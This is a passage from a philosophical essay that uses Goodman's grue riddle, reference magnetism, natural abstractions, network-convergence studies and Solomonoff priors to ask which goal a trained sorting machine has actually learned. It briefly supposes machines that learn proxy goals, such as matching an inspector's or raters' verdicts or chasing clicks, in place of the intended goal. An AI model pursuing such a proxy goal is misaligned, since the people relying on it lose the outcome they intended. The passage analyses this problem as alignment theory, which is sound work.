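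A weaker thesis about naturalness avoids some of these difficulties. Cian Dorr and John Hawthorne suggest that, other things being equal, the more natural a property is, the larger the share of physically possible situations in which someone refers to it. For example, intelligent aliens, if they exist, are far more likely to have a word for triangles than a word for figures with three to five sides in which no side is more than one and a half times as long as any other. This thesis doesn't depend on a theory of what meaning consists in. Unlike Lewis's account, it would also give engineers a reason to expect C over C*, if it holds for trained machines as well as for intelligent aliens. But it is no more help than Lewis's account in choosing between wellbeing and clicks.

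### Moral reference magnets

Some philosophers think that moral terms have an eligibility that does not depend on closeness to physics. They start from a thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons called Moral Twin Earth, in which two communities each use a word "right" to decide what to do and to criticise one another. One community's use of the word tracks good consequences, while the other's tracks respect for certain duties. When they meet and argue about whether to break a promise, they seem to disagree. But if use alone determined reference, their words would refer to different things and they would not be disagreeing.

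Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson explain the disagreement by treating moral properties as reference magnets. If rightness is natural enough, both communities refer to it, even though at least one of them misapplies the word. Some metaphysicians who think that moral facts are not reducible to any others would go further and count goodness as a perfectly natural property, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. On that view, the distance between goodness and physics would not affect how natural goodness is.

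The magnet view could help explain what the designers meant. Two engineers with different moral theories might have meant the same thing by "good", even if neither could define it correctly. But one has to assume that moral properties have a special status, and it is hard to find evidence for that status apart from the verdicts it was meant to explain. The view also allows people to mean something that none of them has in mind. Schwarz objects to such hidden meanings with the example of an invented word for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. On the magnet view, the word might turn out to mean only the members of the administration, without anyone knowing.

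Williams has proposed another explanation, which doesn't rely on naturalness. He holds that the right interpretation of a thinker is the one that makes them as reasonable as possible. Suppose a thinker uses some concept to decide what to avoid and whom to blame. If it is reasonable to blame people for acts that are really wrong, the most charitable interpretation is that the concept refers to wrongness, even when the thinker makes mistakes about which acts are wrong. Williams assumes that some things are worth blaming people for, but not that wrongness is close to physics or privileged by nature.

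But Williams's argument applies only to thinkers whose concept has that role. A machine trained to avoid outputs that raters mark as wrong might have an internal state that tracks those marks and steers the machine away from such outputs. Unless the state also guides something like blame or deliberation about reasons, the argument gives no grounds for saying that it refers to wrongness, and the raters' marks remain the simpler candidate for what it refers to.

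## Naturalness relative to human minds and to learners

Lewis wanted a ranking of properties that would hold even if nobody had ever ranked anything. Goodman did not believe in such a ranking, and explained why people predict with "green" and not "grue" by their long history of predicting with "green". W. V. Quine later explained that history by human biology, and Williams has considered measuring eligibility in an ordinary language such as English. On each of these views "cracked" ranks above "cround", but only relative to people like us. That is a problem if the machine is not like us, unless different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts.

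### A record of past predictions

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Goodman considers hypotheses that have some confirmed instances, no known counterexamples and some cases still to check. Projecting such a hypothesis means adopting it and expecting the unchecked cases to fit. The more often people have projected hypotheses containing a predicate, the more entrenched the predicate is. Projections of any other predicate that applies to exactly the same things also count, so a translation of "green" into another language is as entrenched as "green" itself.

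Entrenchment matters when two hypotheses conflict. The one with the much better entrenched predicate overrides the other, as long as it does not itself conflict with something better entrenched still. Goodman's revised rules then sort hypotheses as follows:

- A hypothesis is projectible if other hypotheses override everything that conflicts with it.
- It is unprojectible if another hypothesis overrides it.
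- It is nonprojectible if it conflicts with another hypothesis and nothing overrides either of them.

Suppose the engineers have watched the machine sort its 10,000 parts and want to predict what it will do with longer ones. "It removes exactly the cracked parts" and "It removes exactly the cround parts" both fit everything they have seen, but give conflicting predictions for the first long part. People have projected claims about cracked pots, bones and beams for thousands of years, but never about cround things. The first hypothesis therefore overrides the second, and the engineers can conclude this without defining cracks in terms of physics.

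"It removes exactly the parts that the inspector would call cracked" is a stronger competitor. People often predict what inspectors, referees and examiners will say, so similar predicates are already fairly well entrenched. If "cracked" is not much better entrenched, then neither hypothesis overrides the other and both are nonprojectible. This seems right, because an engineer with only this evidence has good reason to wonder about H and hardly any reason to wonder about C*.

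New predicates cause more trouble. When chemists first made predictions about gallium, the word had no record. Goodman's rules reduce this problem, since a new predicate loses only if it conflicts with a better entrenched one, and it can inherit entrenchment from more general predicates, as "gallium" could from "metal". But suppose the machine responds to an unnamed texture in the steel that usually accompanies cracks. The correct hypothesis about the machine then contains a predicate with no record, and "It removes exactly the cracked parts" overrides it until a part contradicts the familiar hypothesis.

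Communities can also have different records. Buckner notes that Goodman's conclusion was somewhat pessimistic, since for all we know our own record reflects a historical accident. People who had always projected "grue" would use the same rules to reach the opposite verdict about emeralds, and the rules would give neither community a reason to switch.

Kripke's sceptic would also question whether our record is one of projecting *green*. Every past prediction that anyone has checked would be just as true if "green" had meant grue. Goodman could take the meanings of past words for granted because he was asking which predictions are justified. But we can't assume those meanings if we want entrenchment to explain what people mean, or what makes C the machine's goal.

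### Inherited standards of similarity

Quine argued that the record is not accidental. In a 1969 essay, as Buckner recounts, he proposed that some predicates strike people as obvious candidates for prediction because evolution shaped human perception to respond to some properties and not others. Noticing which things were green helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. On this view, people's sense of which things are alike came before their habits of prediction and explains them. The view also gives people some reason to trust those habits, at least if they are willing to use biology to answer a question about induction.

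This also explains how the engineers can communicate. When one of them shows a new colleague a few cracked parts and says "like these", the colleague goes on in the expected way because both inherited roughly the same standards of similarity, and neither considers cround parts. A shared sense of similarity therefore seems important in determining what the designers meant.

It is less clear that natural selection favours green over grue. Suppose some of our ancestors had expected leaves to be grue, with t set at the year 2100. They would have found food and avoided predators exactly as well as their neighbours, because they all died before 2100. Selection could eliminate only creatures whose switch came early enough to hurt them, just as a cracked 60 cm part in the training set would eliminate C*. A better explanation for why people don't expect grue leaves is that human eyes respond to wavelengths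 of light and contain nothing that would change that response in 2100. This explanation depends on how eyes work, so one would have to look for a corresponding fact about each new kind of learner.

A learner built differently may have different standards. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor, and Buckner gives the example of plumage that looks drab to people but has strong contrasts for the birds. A bird that sorts feathers by those contrasts is following a good rule, even though people would find the piles arbitrary. Quine expected mature sciences to gradually give up the inherited notion of similarity, so he did not think a property has to seem natural to people to support good predictions.

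### Measuring in English

Williams points out that one can keep the rest of Lewis's theory of eligibility but write the definitions in a different language. If the language is the interpreter's own, such as English, he calls the result parochial eligibility.

This has some clear advantages for interpreting the machine's goal. "Cracked" is an English word, so C needs no connectives, while C* still needs four, and nobody has to define a crack in terms of particles. Parochial eligibility also does better than Lewis's measure on some of the simple rivals. "Honest" is one word, and "what raters would mark as honest" is a longer phrase built on it. "Wellbeing" and "click" are one word each, so the goal of getting clicks only ties with wellbeing, whereas it had a large advantage when the vocabulary came from physics.

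Williams objects that English seems an arbitrary choice, since French or Mandarin would do as well. Williams also objects that if English terms mark the best candidates for meaning, the theory will misdescribe what other people mean. Suppose the French apply "vert" to slightly bluer shades than English speakers call "green". We would naturally say that the two words have slightly different meanings. But greenness has a one-word definition in English and the shifted shade does not, so the theory may imply that "vert" means green and that the French often misapply it. Similarly, if a machine consistently removes parts with deep scratches as well as cracked parts, parochial eligibility favours the reading that it wants to remove cracked parts and keeps making mistakes. Williams also imagines speakers in a world made of something for which English has no words. They could surely talk about their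 surroundings, but English would be a poor measure of what they meant.

Measuring eligibility in English is also circular, because English contains words such as "refers" and "means", so the theory no longer explains meaning in other terms. Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, suggests first repairing English by removing the words for meaning and intention, adding words for all the neighbouring shades wherever English picks out one arbitrarily, and dropping terms that rest on confusions. He accepts that some arbitrariness would remain. For example, whether "spork" marks a good candidate for meaning would depend on whether one started from the English of 1900 or of 2000. Since Goodman, English has even contained "grue", so grue would be as eligible as green. Williams doubts that this does much harm, because most of the vocabulary has no grue-like counterpart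 and an interpretation has to fit everything that people say. It could do more harm in the factory. If the engineers adopt "cround" as a word, even just to discuss this problem, C* becomes as short as C, and a machine that only sorts parts has no other utterances for an interpretation to fit.

Williams defends the remaining arbitrariness by comparing it to the choice of which side of the road to drive on. He draws on Hartry Field's argument that a theory of reference need only give whole sentences the right truth conditions. Two theories that do so may assign different referents to "cat", but the choice between them is a matter of convention. This defence does not extend to C and C*, because the machine can succeed under one and fail under the other. Williams makes a similar point about desires when he says that wanting there to be no suffering at all is quite different from wanting none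 within some restricted domain.

For goals, then, the choice of vocabulary needs a justification. The designers think in English, or something close to it, which is a good reason to use English when asking what they meant, but not when asking what the machine's goal is. If we measured in the machine's own concepts instead, we would first have to know what those are, and "cround" might be among them. The difficulty would mostly disappear if people and machines ended up with the same concepts.

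### Natural abstractions and natural latents

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed that humans and other learners end up with roughly the same concepts. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, most details of a physical system make no difference to anything far away, so a short summary contains nearly all the information that matters at a distance. For example, the exact positions of the molecules in a room make almost no difference to someone outside it, but the temperature may. Wentworth also proposes that a wide variety of minds that learn about the same world will come to use approximately the same summaries, and that everyday human concepts are among them.

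*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a result that could explain part of this. It concerns two learners, Alice and Bob, who have each built a probabilistic model of the same environment. Their models make the same predictions about two observable things, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, but each model explains these observations with its own hidden variables, called latents. The result gives conditions under which Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever latent Bob uses.

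The answer involves two conditions on Alice's latent:

- Mediation: given the value of the latent, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are independent.
- Redundancy: one can work out the value of the latent from X<sub>1</sub> alone, and also from X<sub>2</sub> alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. For example, temperature is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated chunks of a gas in equilibrium. Measuring either chunk reveals the temperature, and once we know the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk gives us no further information about the other.

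Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latent meets the mediation condition, and show that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. If her latent is natural, she can recover it from X<sub>1</sub> and from X<sub>2</sub> separately, so it is part of the information they share. Bob's latent must contain all of that shared information, because otherwise X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> would not be independent given its value. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's. Conversely, Bob could use X<sub>1</sub> itself as his latent, since X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are trivially independent given X<sub>1</sub>. If Alice's guarantee covers this choice, X<sub>1</sub> must determine her latent. Bob could also use X<sub>2</sub>, so X<sub>2</sub> must determine it too.

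The theorem holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches are independent given the bias. The same side nearly always wins both batches, and seeing the second leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first. (A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty.) So anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first batch.

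In the factory, suppose a camera takes a close-up of each end of a part. Every crack runs from end to end, so it shows up in both pictures. The pictures have nothing else in common, and neither shows the part's length. Then being cracked is a natural latent for the two pictures, but being cround is not, because nobody can tell whether a part is cround from a close-up without knowing its length. If a tenth of cracked parts and a tenth of uncracked parts are long, either picture leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the part is cround. People who used "cround" as a basic word would calculate the same figure, so this reason for preferring "cracked" passes the redescription test.

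Unfortunately, this depends on the length being hidden. Suppose the camera takes two full-length pictures instead. The pictures now share information about the length too, so the natural latent is the pair "cracked or sound, short or long". But the pair "cround or not cround, short or long" contains the same information, since we can work out either pair from the other. The theorem doesn't distinguish between latents that determine each other, so it gives no reason to prefer a learner who thinks in terms of "cracked" to one who thinks in terms of "cround".

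The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, so it doesn't apply if Bob expects the emeralds found after t to be blue. It therefore takes Goodman's problem as already solved for the observations in question. Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide what they observe into X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, which raises the question of what makes some divisions better than others. (Whether this brings back metaphysical realism is a question for later.) A natural latent may not exist, and where one does, the translation from Bob's latent to Alice's may be hard to find even though Bob's determines Alice's.

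Wentworth and Lorell offer informal reasons why learners would use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observations, which should suit a system with limited room for information. It is also the largest variable that one can recover from each observation separately, which should suit a system that has to work when some of its inputs are missing or unreliable. These reasons are plausible, but experiments would have to show whether real networks converge.

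### Do networks converge?

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Inputs that the network treats as similar have representations that are close together. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as networks grow more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text.

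To test this, Huh and colleagues took captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the pictures that a vision model placed nearest to it and the captions that a language model placed nearest to its caption, then measured how much the two sets of neighbours overlapped. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. The highest score was only 0.16, where 1 means perfect overlap, and they left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

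They suggested three causes. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for representations to differ. Larger networks are more likely to find the best available representation, if there is one. Networks may also be biased towards simple solutions. But Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that have to do well at many tasks, and allow that a system built for one purpose, as the sorting machine is, may find shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

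Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe an experiment in which Schnaus and colleagues matched image categories to words without any paired examples, using only the pattern of similarities within each model. On a benchmark with ten categories, they got 51.1% right, compared with 10% expected from guessing.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) questioned how informative these scores are in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. When they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, some measures still gave substantial similarity scores. This spurious similarity was greater for networks that represent each item with a longer list of numbers. It was also greater for deeper networks, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs. After they corrected for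 this, the correlation between one standard measure of overall similarity and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for overlap between neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are close neighbours, but not on how far apart items are.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the agreement about neighbours is very detailed. With only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may just be the only other car. When they searched among 15 million items, the overlap between the vision model's ten nearest neighbours and the language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but the two sets of neighbours were almost entirely different. For example, a car's nearest neighbour might be a car seen from the same angle in a vision model, and a car of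 the same make in a language model. Agreement between pairs of vision models persisted. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies seem to conflict partly because their tests differ in strength. An item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a collection of 15 million than in one of 1,024, so Koepke and colleagues required much finer agreement in the larger collection. When the number of neighbours grows along with the collection, the overlap stays fairly stable, as Koepke and colleagues also found. Shi and colleagues add that the correction for choosing the best pair of layers may have removed the trend in overall similarity, so they regard convergence at that level as an open question. They are also unconvinced by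 *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), which found large-scale agreement by linking all the items into a single network of shortest connections. About 88% of the connections that two models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the large-scale agreement was mostly the same agreement about close neighbours.

Agreement about broad categories is still a substantial finding, and it may be enough for most learners to form some concept close to "cracked". But C and H differ only over the faintest cracks, and honesty differs from what raters would mark as honest only in the details. The evidence for convergence is weakest at the level of detail where the intended goal differs from its simple rivals.

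Agreement also doesn't show that the shared concepts are privileged independently of minds. Ramidi and Scharp accept that there is a shared structure but point out that it includes dragons. English and Portuguese text both put the word for "dragon" near the words for "serpent" and "monster", and pictures of dragons show the same pattern. Ramidi and Scharp also use grue and bleen to argue that many everyday words might need complicated, grue-like definitions in terms of whatever is fundamental. The shared structure might instead exist because humans on Earth produced all the data. This is a serious objection to treating convergence as evidence for Lewis's ranking. It matters much less if the goal is only a vocabulary that people and machines share, since concepts that machines learn from human data would serve that purpose well.

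### Features that people cannot see

Networks can also converge on classifications that people do not share. Buckner discusses adversarial examples, which are inputs that researchers have altered to fool a network. In a well-known case, a change too slight for people to notice led a network to classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence. Many such pictures also fooled networks with other designs, often producing the same wrong label, although researchers had at first expected each picture to fool only the network they had designed it for.

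An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 suggests why. They trained networks only on altered pictures whose labels matched the alterations, so the labels looked wrong to people. The networks still did well on ordinary photographs they had never seen. When the researchers removed such features from the training pictures, the resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs. The features seem to be patterns that help predict what a photograph shows but that people cannot perceive.

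Buckner warns against immediately concluding that networks have discovered real properties that humans can't see. Some useful features are artefacts of the equipment, like lens flare, which shows roughly where a bright light is but isn't an object in the scene. He also mentions a study by Zhou and Firestone in which people guessed better than chance which labels a network had given to seemingly meaningless images. So the gap between human and machine judgments of similarity may be smaller than the panda example suggests.

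Still, these findings count against any ranking that depends on human standards. Suppose the sorting machine does respond to an unnamed texture that accompanies cracks in the factory's steel. Its goal might then be to remove parts with that texture. This reading contains no arbitrary switch and may be very simple in the machine's own terms. But no related entrenched term is specific enough, people would not notice the similarity between the parts, and the shortest English definition might take pages. All three human rankings would therefore put C well ahead, which would be wrong for this machine.

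### Whether convergence excludes C* or H

Convergence counts against C*, but only indirectly. Alignment scores alone can't count against it, because researchers calculate them from finitely many inputs. Two networks that reorganised their representations for every picture taken after next March would get the same score today as two networks that did not.

A better argument is that separately trained machines are unlikely to agree by coincidence. Suppose the factory trains twenty machines on the same 10,000 parts, each with different random starting values, and then tests them on long parts. If the machines had learned gerrymandered goals, we would expect them to disagree, since a switch could occur at 61 cm, at 75 cm, or with a change of alloy, and the training data fit all of these equally well. If all twenty remove the long cracked parts, it is very unlikely that each has a switch that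 the tests happened to miss. The argument is weaker for boundaries that come from training itself, because all the machines share them. No training part was as long as 57 cm, so all the machines might start to behave strangely at about that length. They might also all change when training ends.

The same argument does not exclude H. All twenty machines learned from one inspector's labels, so if matching the inspector is an easy goal to learn, all twenty may have learned it. Their agreement would then have a common cause unrelated to whether the labels were right.

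The concepts needed for H are also likely to be shared. If we had two large batches of the inspector's verdicts on parts with faint cracks, we could estimate from either batch how faint a crack has to be before the inspector misses it. Given that threshold, the two batches would be roughly independent. The threshold is therefore close to being a natural latent, and it is useful to any learner that predicts the labels well. Similar reasoning applies to raters' opinions of honesty and to users' clicks. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that convergence can show that networks represent the world correctly only if we have a separate criterion for what a representation is about. H illustrates the need for this criterion, because a state that reliably responds to cracks in training could represent either the cracks or the inspector's opinion of them.

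Even if we knew that the machine had both concepts, and that they were the same as ours, we would not know which one its goal involves. The engineers also have both concepts. They understand what it would be to remove the parts that the inspector would call cracked, but that isn't what they want.

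## Simplicity priors and the choice of language

Lewis measured the length of definitions in the vocabulary of physics, and Williams considered measuring it in English. Computer scientists measure length in bits, and they have a theorem that seems to make the choice of vocabulary less important. Some of them have hoped for an objective version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Such a principle would count against C* without assuming that any properties are privileged, and it would quantify how much less likely C* is than C.

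### Description length and Solomonoff's prior

A universal machine is a computer that can run any program. If we choose one and write its programs as strings of 0s and 1s, the Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence or rule is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) compares an endless run of 0s with a sequence of ten 0s followed by endless 1s. A program for the first only has to print 0 repeatedly, while a program for the second also has to keep count, so it is longer in an ordinary programming language. The two sequences agree for ten places and then diverge, much like green and grue.

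In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned this idea into a method of prediction. If a fair coin toss determines each bit fed to a universal machine, the chance of feeding it a particular program of K bits is 2<sup>−K</sup>, so each extra bit halves the chance. Solomonoff's prior gives a sequence the total chance of all the programs that produce it. To predict the next bit, one compares the probabilities the prior gives to the two possible continuations.

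This method does learn. If a 40-bit program generates the sequence, the method gives the correct next bit a probability of a half or less at most 40 times, however long the sequence is. Each time this happens, the probability that the method has given to the sequence so far at least halves, and it can't fall below the 2<sup>−40</sup> that the program contributes.

### C, C* and H in bits

We can give the readings of the sorting machine's goal weights of the same kind. Nobody knows the true lengths, so let us stipulate some:

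| Reading | Length | Weight compared with C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C: remove cracked parts | 40 bits | 1 |
| C*: the same, but reversed from 57 cm | 58 bits | 1/262,144 |
| H: remove what the inspector would call cracked | 35 bits | 32 |

C* needs 18 more bits than C to describe its exception, so a prior that halves with each extra bit favors C over C* by a factor of 2<sup>18</sup>, or 262,144. H is the shortest because this language has a short name for the inspector's verdicts. In Lewis's vocabulary, H would probably be longer than C.

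There are many other readings like C*, with switches at other lengths or for certain alloys. A thousand of them at 58 bits each would together have about 0.4% of C's weight. Even infinitely many need not have a large total weight. Suppose each one consists of an 8-bit marker for "with this exception", the 40 bits of C, and a description of the exception. Because the machine must be able to detect where each description ends, Kraft's inequality limits the total weight of all possible descriptions to 1. So all these readings together have at most 2<sup>−8</sup> of C's weight, again about 0.4%.

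But all three readings in the table fit everything the machine has done. By Bayes' rule, we multiply each reading's weight by the probability of the new data under that reading. The machine's 10,000 verdicts had probability 1 under C, C* and H, so the ratios between the readings' weights haven't changed, and further short parts won't change them. If these were the only candidates, H would have a probability of about 97% both before and after the machine sorted the parts.

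The prior also makes the trade-off between fit and simplicity exact, where Lewis left it vague. Suppose the inspector missed one crack during training, and the machine learned to keep that part. C no longer fits, but "C, except for part 4,217" does. Picking out one part in 10,000 takes about 13 bits, so with the marker this reading needs about 61 bits. H still needs only 35, so the prior now favours H by tens of millions to one. Each further mistake by the inspector shifts the odds more towards H.

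### The invariance theorem

All these lengths depend on the choice of universal machine. The invariance theorem limits how much they can vary. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K<sub>U</sub>(x) − K<sub>V</sub>(x)| ≤ c

where K<sub>U</sub>(x) is the length of the shortest program for x on U. The proof is short. Since U is universal, it can run an interpreter for V's programs. If we put this interpreter in front of V's shortest program for x, we get a program for x on U. The extra length is just the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on x. The same works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

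This theorem is the main reason people have called Kolmogorov complexity objective. But c can easily be larger than the differences that matter in the factory. Suppose the lengths above are for U, and build V as follows. If the first bit of a program is 1, V carries out C*. If it is 0, V runs the rest of the program on U. V can run everything U can, so it is universal too.

| Reading | Length on U | Length on V |
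| --- | --- | --- |
| C | 40 bits | 41 bits |
| C* | 58 bits | 1 bit |
| H | 35 bits | 36 bits |

On V, C* outweighs C by a factor of 2<sup>40</sup>, or about a trillion, and H by a factor of about 34 billion. This is consistent with the theorem, because no length has changed by more than 57 bits. A less contrived example is a language in which "cround" is a basic word. If C* takes 40 bits in that language and C takes 58, their original ratio is exactly reversed.

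Solomonoff's prior therefore fails the redescription test. Neth calls universal machines like V "gruesome" and points out that, without a principled reason to prefer a natural machine, the prior gives no reason to expect the next emerald to be green.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains why "up to a constant" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. For any two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per bit approaches zero as sequences get longer, but for a fixed sequence, we can make the difference as large as we like by choosing different machines. Our question about the factory is of the second kind, because we are comparing particular short readings and someone still has to choose the machine.

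Solomonoff spent a long time looking for a best machine to choose. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, recounts that he eventually accepted the choice as subjective, an expression of what a person already believes. Markus Müller tried to construct a machine-independent version of the prior and concluded that the dependence can't be removed completely. A metaphysical realist could choose a machine whose basic operations correspond to natural properties, but then the realism, not the mathematics, would rule out C*.

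### Why the prior does not wash out in time

Defenders of Solomonoff's prior often reply that the choice of machine matters only at the start. No version of the prior gives probability zero to anything that another version gives positive probability, so a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins implies that the predictions of any two versions will almost surely converge as data accumulate. Bayesians say that the prior "washes out."

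But washing out requires data on which the hypotheses disagree. As long as only short parts arrive, someone who uses V will keep preferring C* to C by a trillion to one. The first long part can change this, but by then the engineers can watch what the machine does with it. Another universal machine, as easy to build as V, has a one-bit program for a switch at 61 cm, and after any finite number of observations, some gruesome machine still favours a switch just beyond the data. The guarantee of at most 40 bad predictions doesn't help, because the prediction about the first long part may be one of them.

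Neth adds a practical problem. No algorithm can compute the prior, because none can find the shortest program for every sequence. We could approximate it by stopping the search for shorter programs after a fixed time, but two such approximations need not converge, even in the long run.

The reason goes back to an argument that Putnam published in 1963. For any method of prediction that a computer can carry out, a computer can also generate a sequence by writing down, at each step, the bit to which the method gives the lower probability. The method never does better on this sequence than random guessing, and it must have given the whole sequence probability zero. Another method may give probability zero to different sequences. The convergence theorem then no longer applies, and the same evidence may even drive the two methods towards complete disagreement.

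Neth concludes that defenders face a dilemma, because nobody can use the true priors, which do converge, and the approximations we can use may never converge. We could insist on approximations that all rule out the same computable patterns in advance, but the appeal of Solomonoff's prior was that it ruled out none.

### Does simplicity explain the success?

Solomonoff also proved that his method's predictions converge to the correct probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data. This suggests an argument for Occam's razor: the method prefers simple hypotheses and is reliable, so preferring simple hypotheses leads to the truth.

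Sterkenburg's 2016 paper shows what is wrong with this argument, using a theorem by Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter about two ways of constructing predictors. One way is to choose a universal machine and weight its programs by length. The other is to take all the hypotheses that a computer can approximate and give them any positive weights that it can also approximate, without reference to length. The two ways produce exactly the same predictors. So a predictor that starts with C* a trillion times as likely as C can still be a Solomonoff predictor, with the same guarantee of eventual success. The guarantee comes from giving every hypothesis some weight, and it doesn't depend on giving simple ones more.

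The 2026 paper goes further, arguing that every predictor favours simplicity in some description language. For any computable method, we can find a universal machine and a limit on computing time that make the method count as an approximation to Solomonoff's. The advice to approximate Solomonoff's prior therefore gives almost no guidance until someone picks a language, and an argument for a language is an argument for a particular inductive bias. Sterkenburg likewise treats experiments in which neural networks lean towards functions that compress well as showing an interesting fact about one specific bias, not as evidence that networks approximate a universal one.

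### Aaronson's small-n effect

A more optimistic view is that the choice of language matters, but not very much. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) accepts that the choice could affect predictions about emeralds, but calls grue a "small-n effect" that matters less as learning problems become more complicated.

The argument uses a simple version of the guarantee from learning theory that gave no assurance about long parts. Suppose a learner picks a rule from a list of N rules, and its choice fits m examples. We can be confident to degree 1 − δ that this rule will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of further examples if

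m ≥ (1/ε) ln(N/δ)

With ε and δ both at 1%, a learner choosing among all 2<sup>40</sup> rules with 40-bit descriptions needs 3,234 examples, and one choosing among 2<sup>58</sup> rules needs 4,481. So if a learner describes rules in terms of "cround", and needs 58 bits instead of 40 to express C, the guarantee requires about 1,250 more parts as examples. This increase is modest, and it becomes negligible for rules that take millions of bits, since the learner has to define "cracked" only once.

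The guarantee still covers only further parts from the same mix, which Aaronson considers its most serious drawback. The comparison with millions of bits is also misleading if we want to know which goal is more likely. Adding 18 bits to a million-bit goal makes it only 0.002% longer but divides its weight by 262,144, because the prior depends on the difference between the two lengths rather than their ratio.

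Aaronson doesn't claim to have solved the riddle. He thinks grue goes "against the grain of the world", and that the reason has more to do with the world than with human concepts. A metaphysical realist would agree.

### What instruments can measure

Scorzato's solution is meant to limit the choice of language without a list of natural properties. It starts from a trick that makes any theory short. We combine all the theory's assumptions into a single quantity, Ξ, that is zero exactly when they all hold. The whole theory is then "Ξ = 0". A language with "cround" shortens a theory in the same way, on a smaller scale.

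Scorzato argues that the trick usually fails when we ask how to measure the new quantity. A single direct measurement gives one value with a margin of error, such as 20 ± 1 °C, and never "either 20 ± 1 °C or 30 ± 1 °C". More generally, the possible values should form a convex region, meaning any value between two possible values is also possible.

Suppose the sorting machine measures the width of cracks. A grue-like counterpart of width could equal the width for parts shorter than 57 cm, and 5 mm minus the width for longer parts. Now suppose a part measures 57 ± 1 cm and its crack measures 1 ± 0.1 mm. The crack's grue-like width is between 0.9 and 1.1 mm if the part is shorter than 57 cm, and between 3.9 and 4.1 mm if it is longer. Reporting a single range from 0.9 to 4.1 mm would discard information from the instruments, and reporting only one of the two ranges would claim more precision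 than we have.

Scorzato therefore counts two formulations of a theory as equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and allow the same measurements with the same precision. The complexity of the theory is the length of its shortest equivalent formulation in any language, so nobody has to choose a language. "Ξ = 0" is usually not an equivalent formulation, and a theory about grue needs an extra step to define grue in terms of things we can measure directly.

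In reply to the objection that somebody could build an instrument that measures grue directly, Scorzato argues that we can choose which concepts are basic in our logic, but not what our instruments can do. A device that combined a colorimeter and a clock would still have split margins of error. A device that measured grue directly, as precisely as we measure colour, would require new laws of physics and new measurable quantities, which would make the theory longer.

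This is a better response to the redescription test than a plain count of bits, because renaming a quantity doesn't change what a colorimeter does. But it relies on ordinary physics to predict how instruments will behave around time t, or around 57 cm if no part has yet been that long. Ordinary physics also has grue-like rivals, which fit all past measurements but predict different future ones. Scorzato would presumably answer that physicists reject those rivals because they are more complex, but this answer uses the measure of complexity that the instruments were supposed to justify. The circularity may be harmless for Scorzato, who aims to describe how scientists choose theories and not to show that their choices will succeed. It is a bigger problem for engineers who want to know what will happen to the first long part.

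The proposal also does little to rule out H. The inspector's verdicts are at least as easy to record as cracks are. And Scorzato discards a theory only if it is clearly worse than a rival in accuracy or complexity and no better in the other. If we can't estimate complexity to within five bits, his rule discards neither C nor H.

### Fixing long cases by symmetry

A symmetry condition can sometimes determine how a rule extends to new cases without measuring length at all. Lewis, Ghani and colleagues (2025), in *Filter Equivariant Functions*, start from quus and then look for functions whose behaviour on short lists fixes their behaviour on long ones. (This Lewis is Owen Lewis, a computer scientist.)

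Their condition concerns filtering, which means removing every item of certain kinds from a list. A function is filter equivariant if filtering its input always gives the same result as filtering its output. Reversing a list has this property. If we remove 4 from [2, 4, 3] and then reverse, we get [3, 2]. If we reverse first, we get [3, 4, 2], and removing 4 gives [3, 2] again. The condition excludes a quus-like function that reverses lists of up to two items and leaves longer lists alone. Removing 4 first still gives [3, 2], but applying the function first leaves [2, 4, 3], and removing 4 then gives [2, 3].

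Lewis and colleagues prove that if a function is filter equivariant, its results on lists with two distinct items determine its results on all longer lists. For example, suppose that we want to know what such a function does to [3, 2, 1, 2], and we have seen three of its results:

- [2, 1, 2] becomes [1, 2, 2].
- [3, 2, 2] becomes [2, 2, 3].
- [3, 1] becomes [1, 3].

To combine the three results, we repeatedly take the item that comes first in every list that still contains it, and cross it off those lists.

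| Step | Remaining results | Next item |
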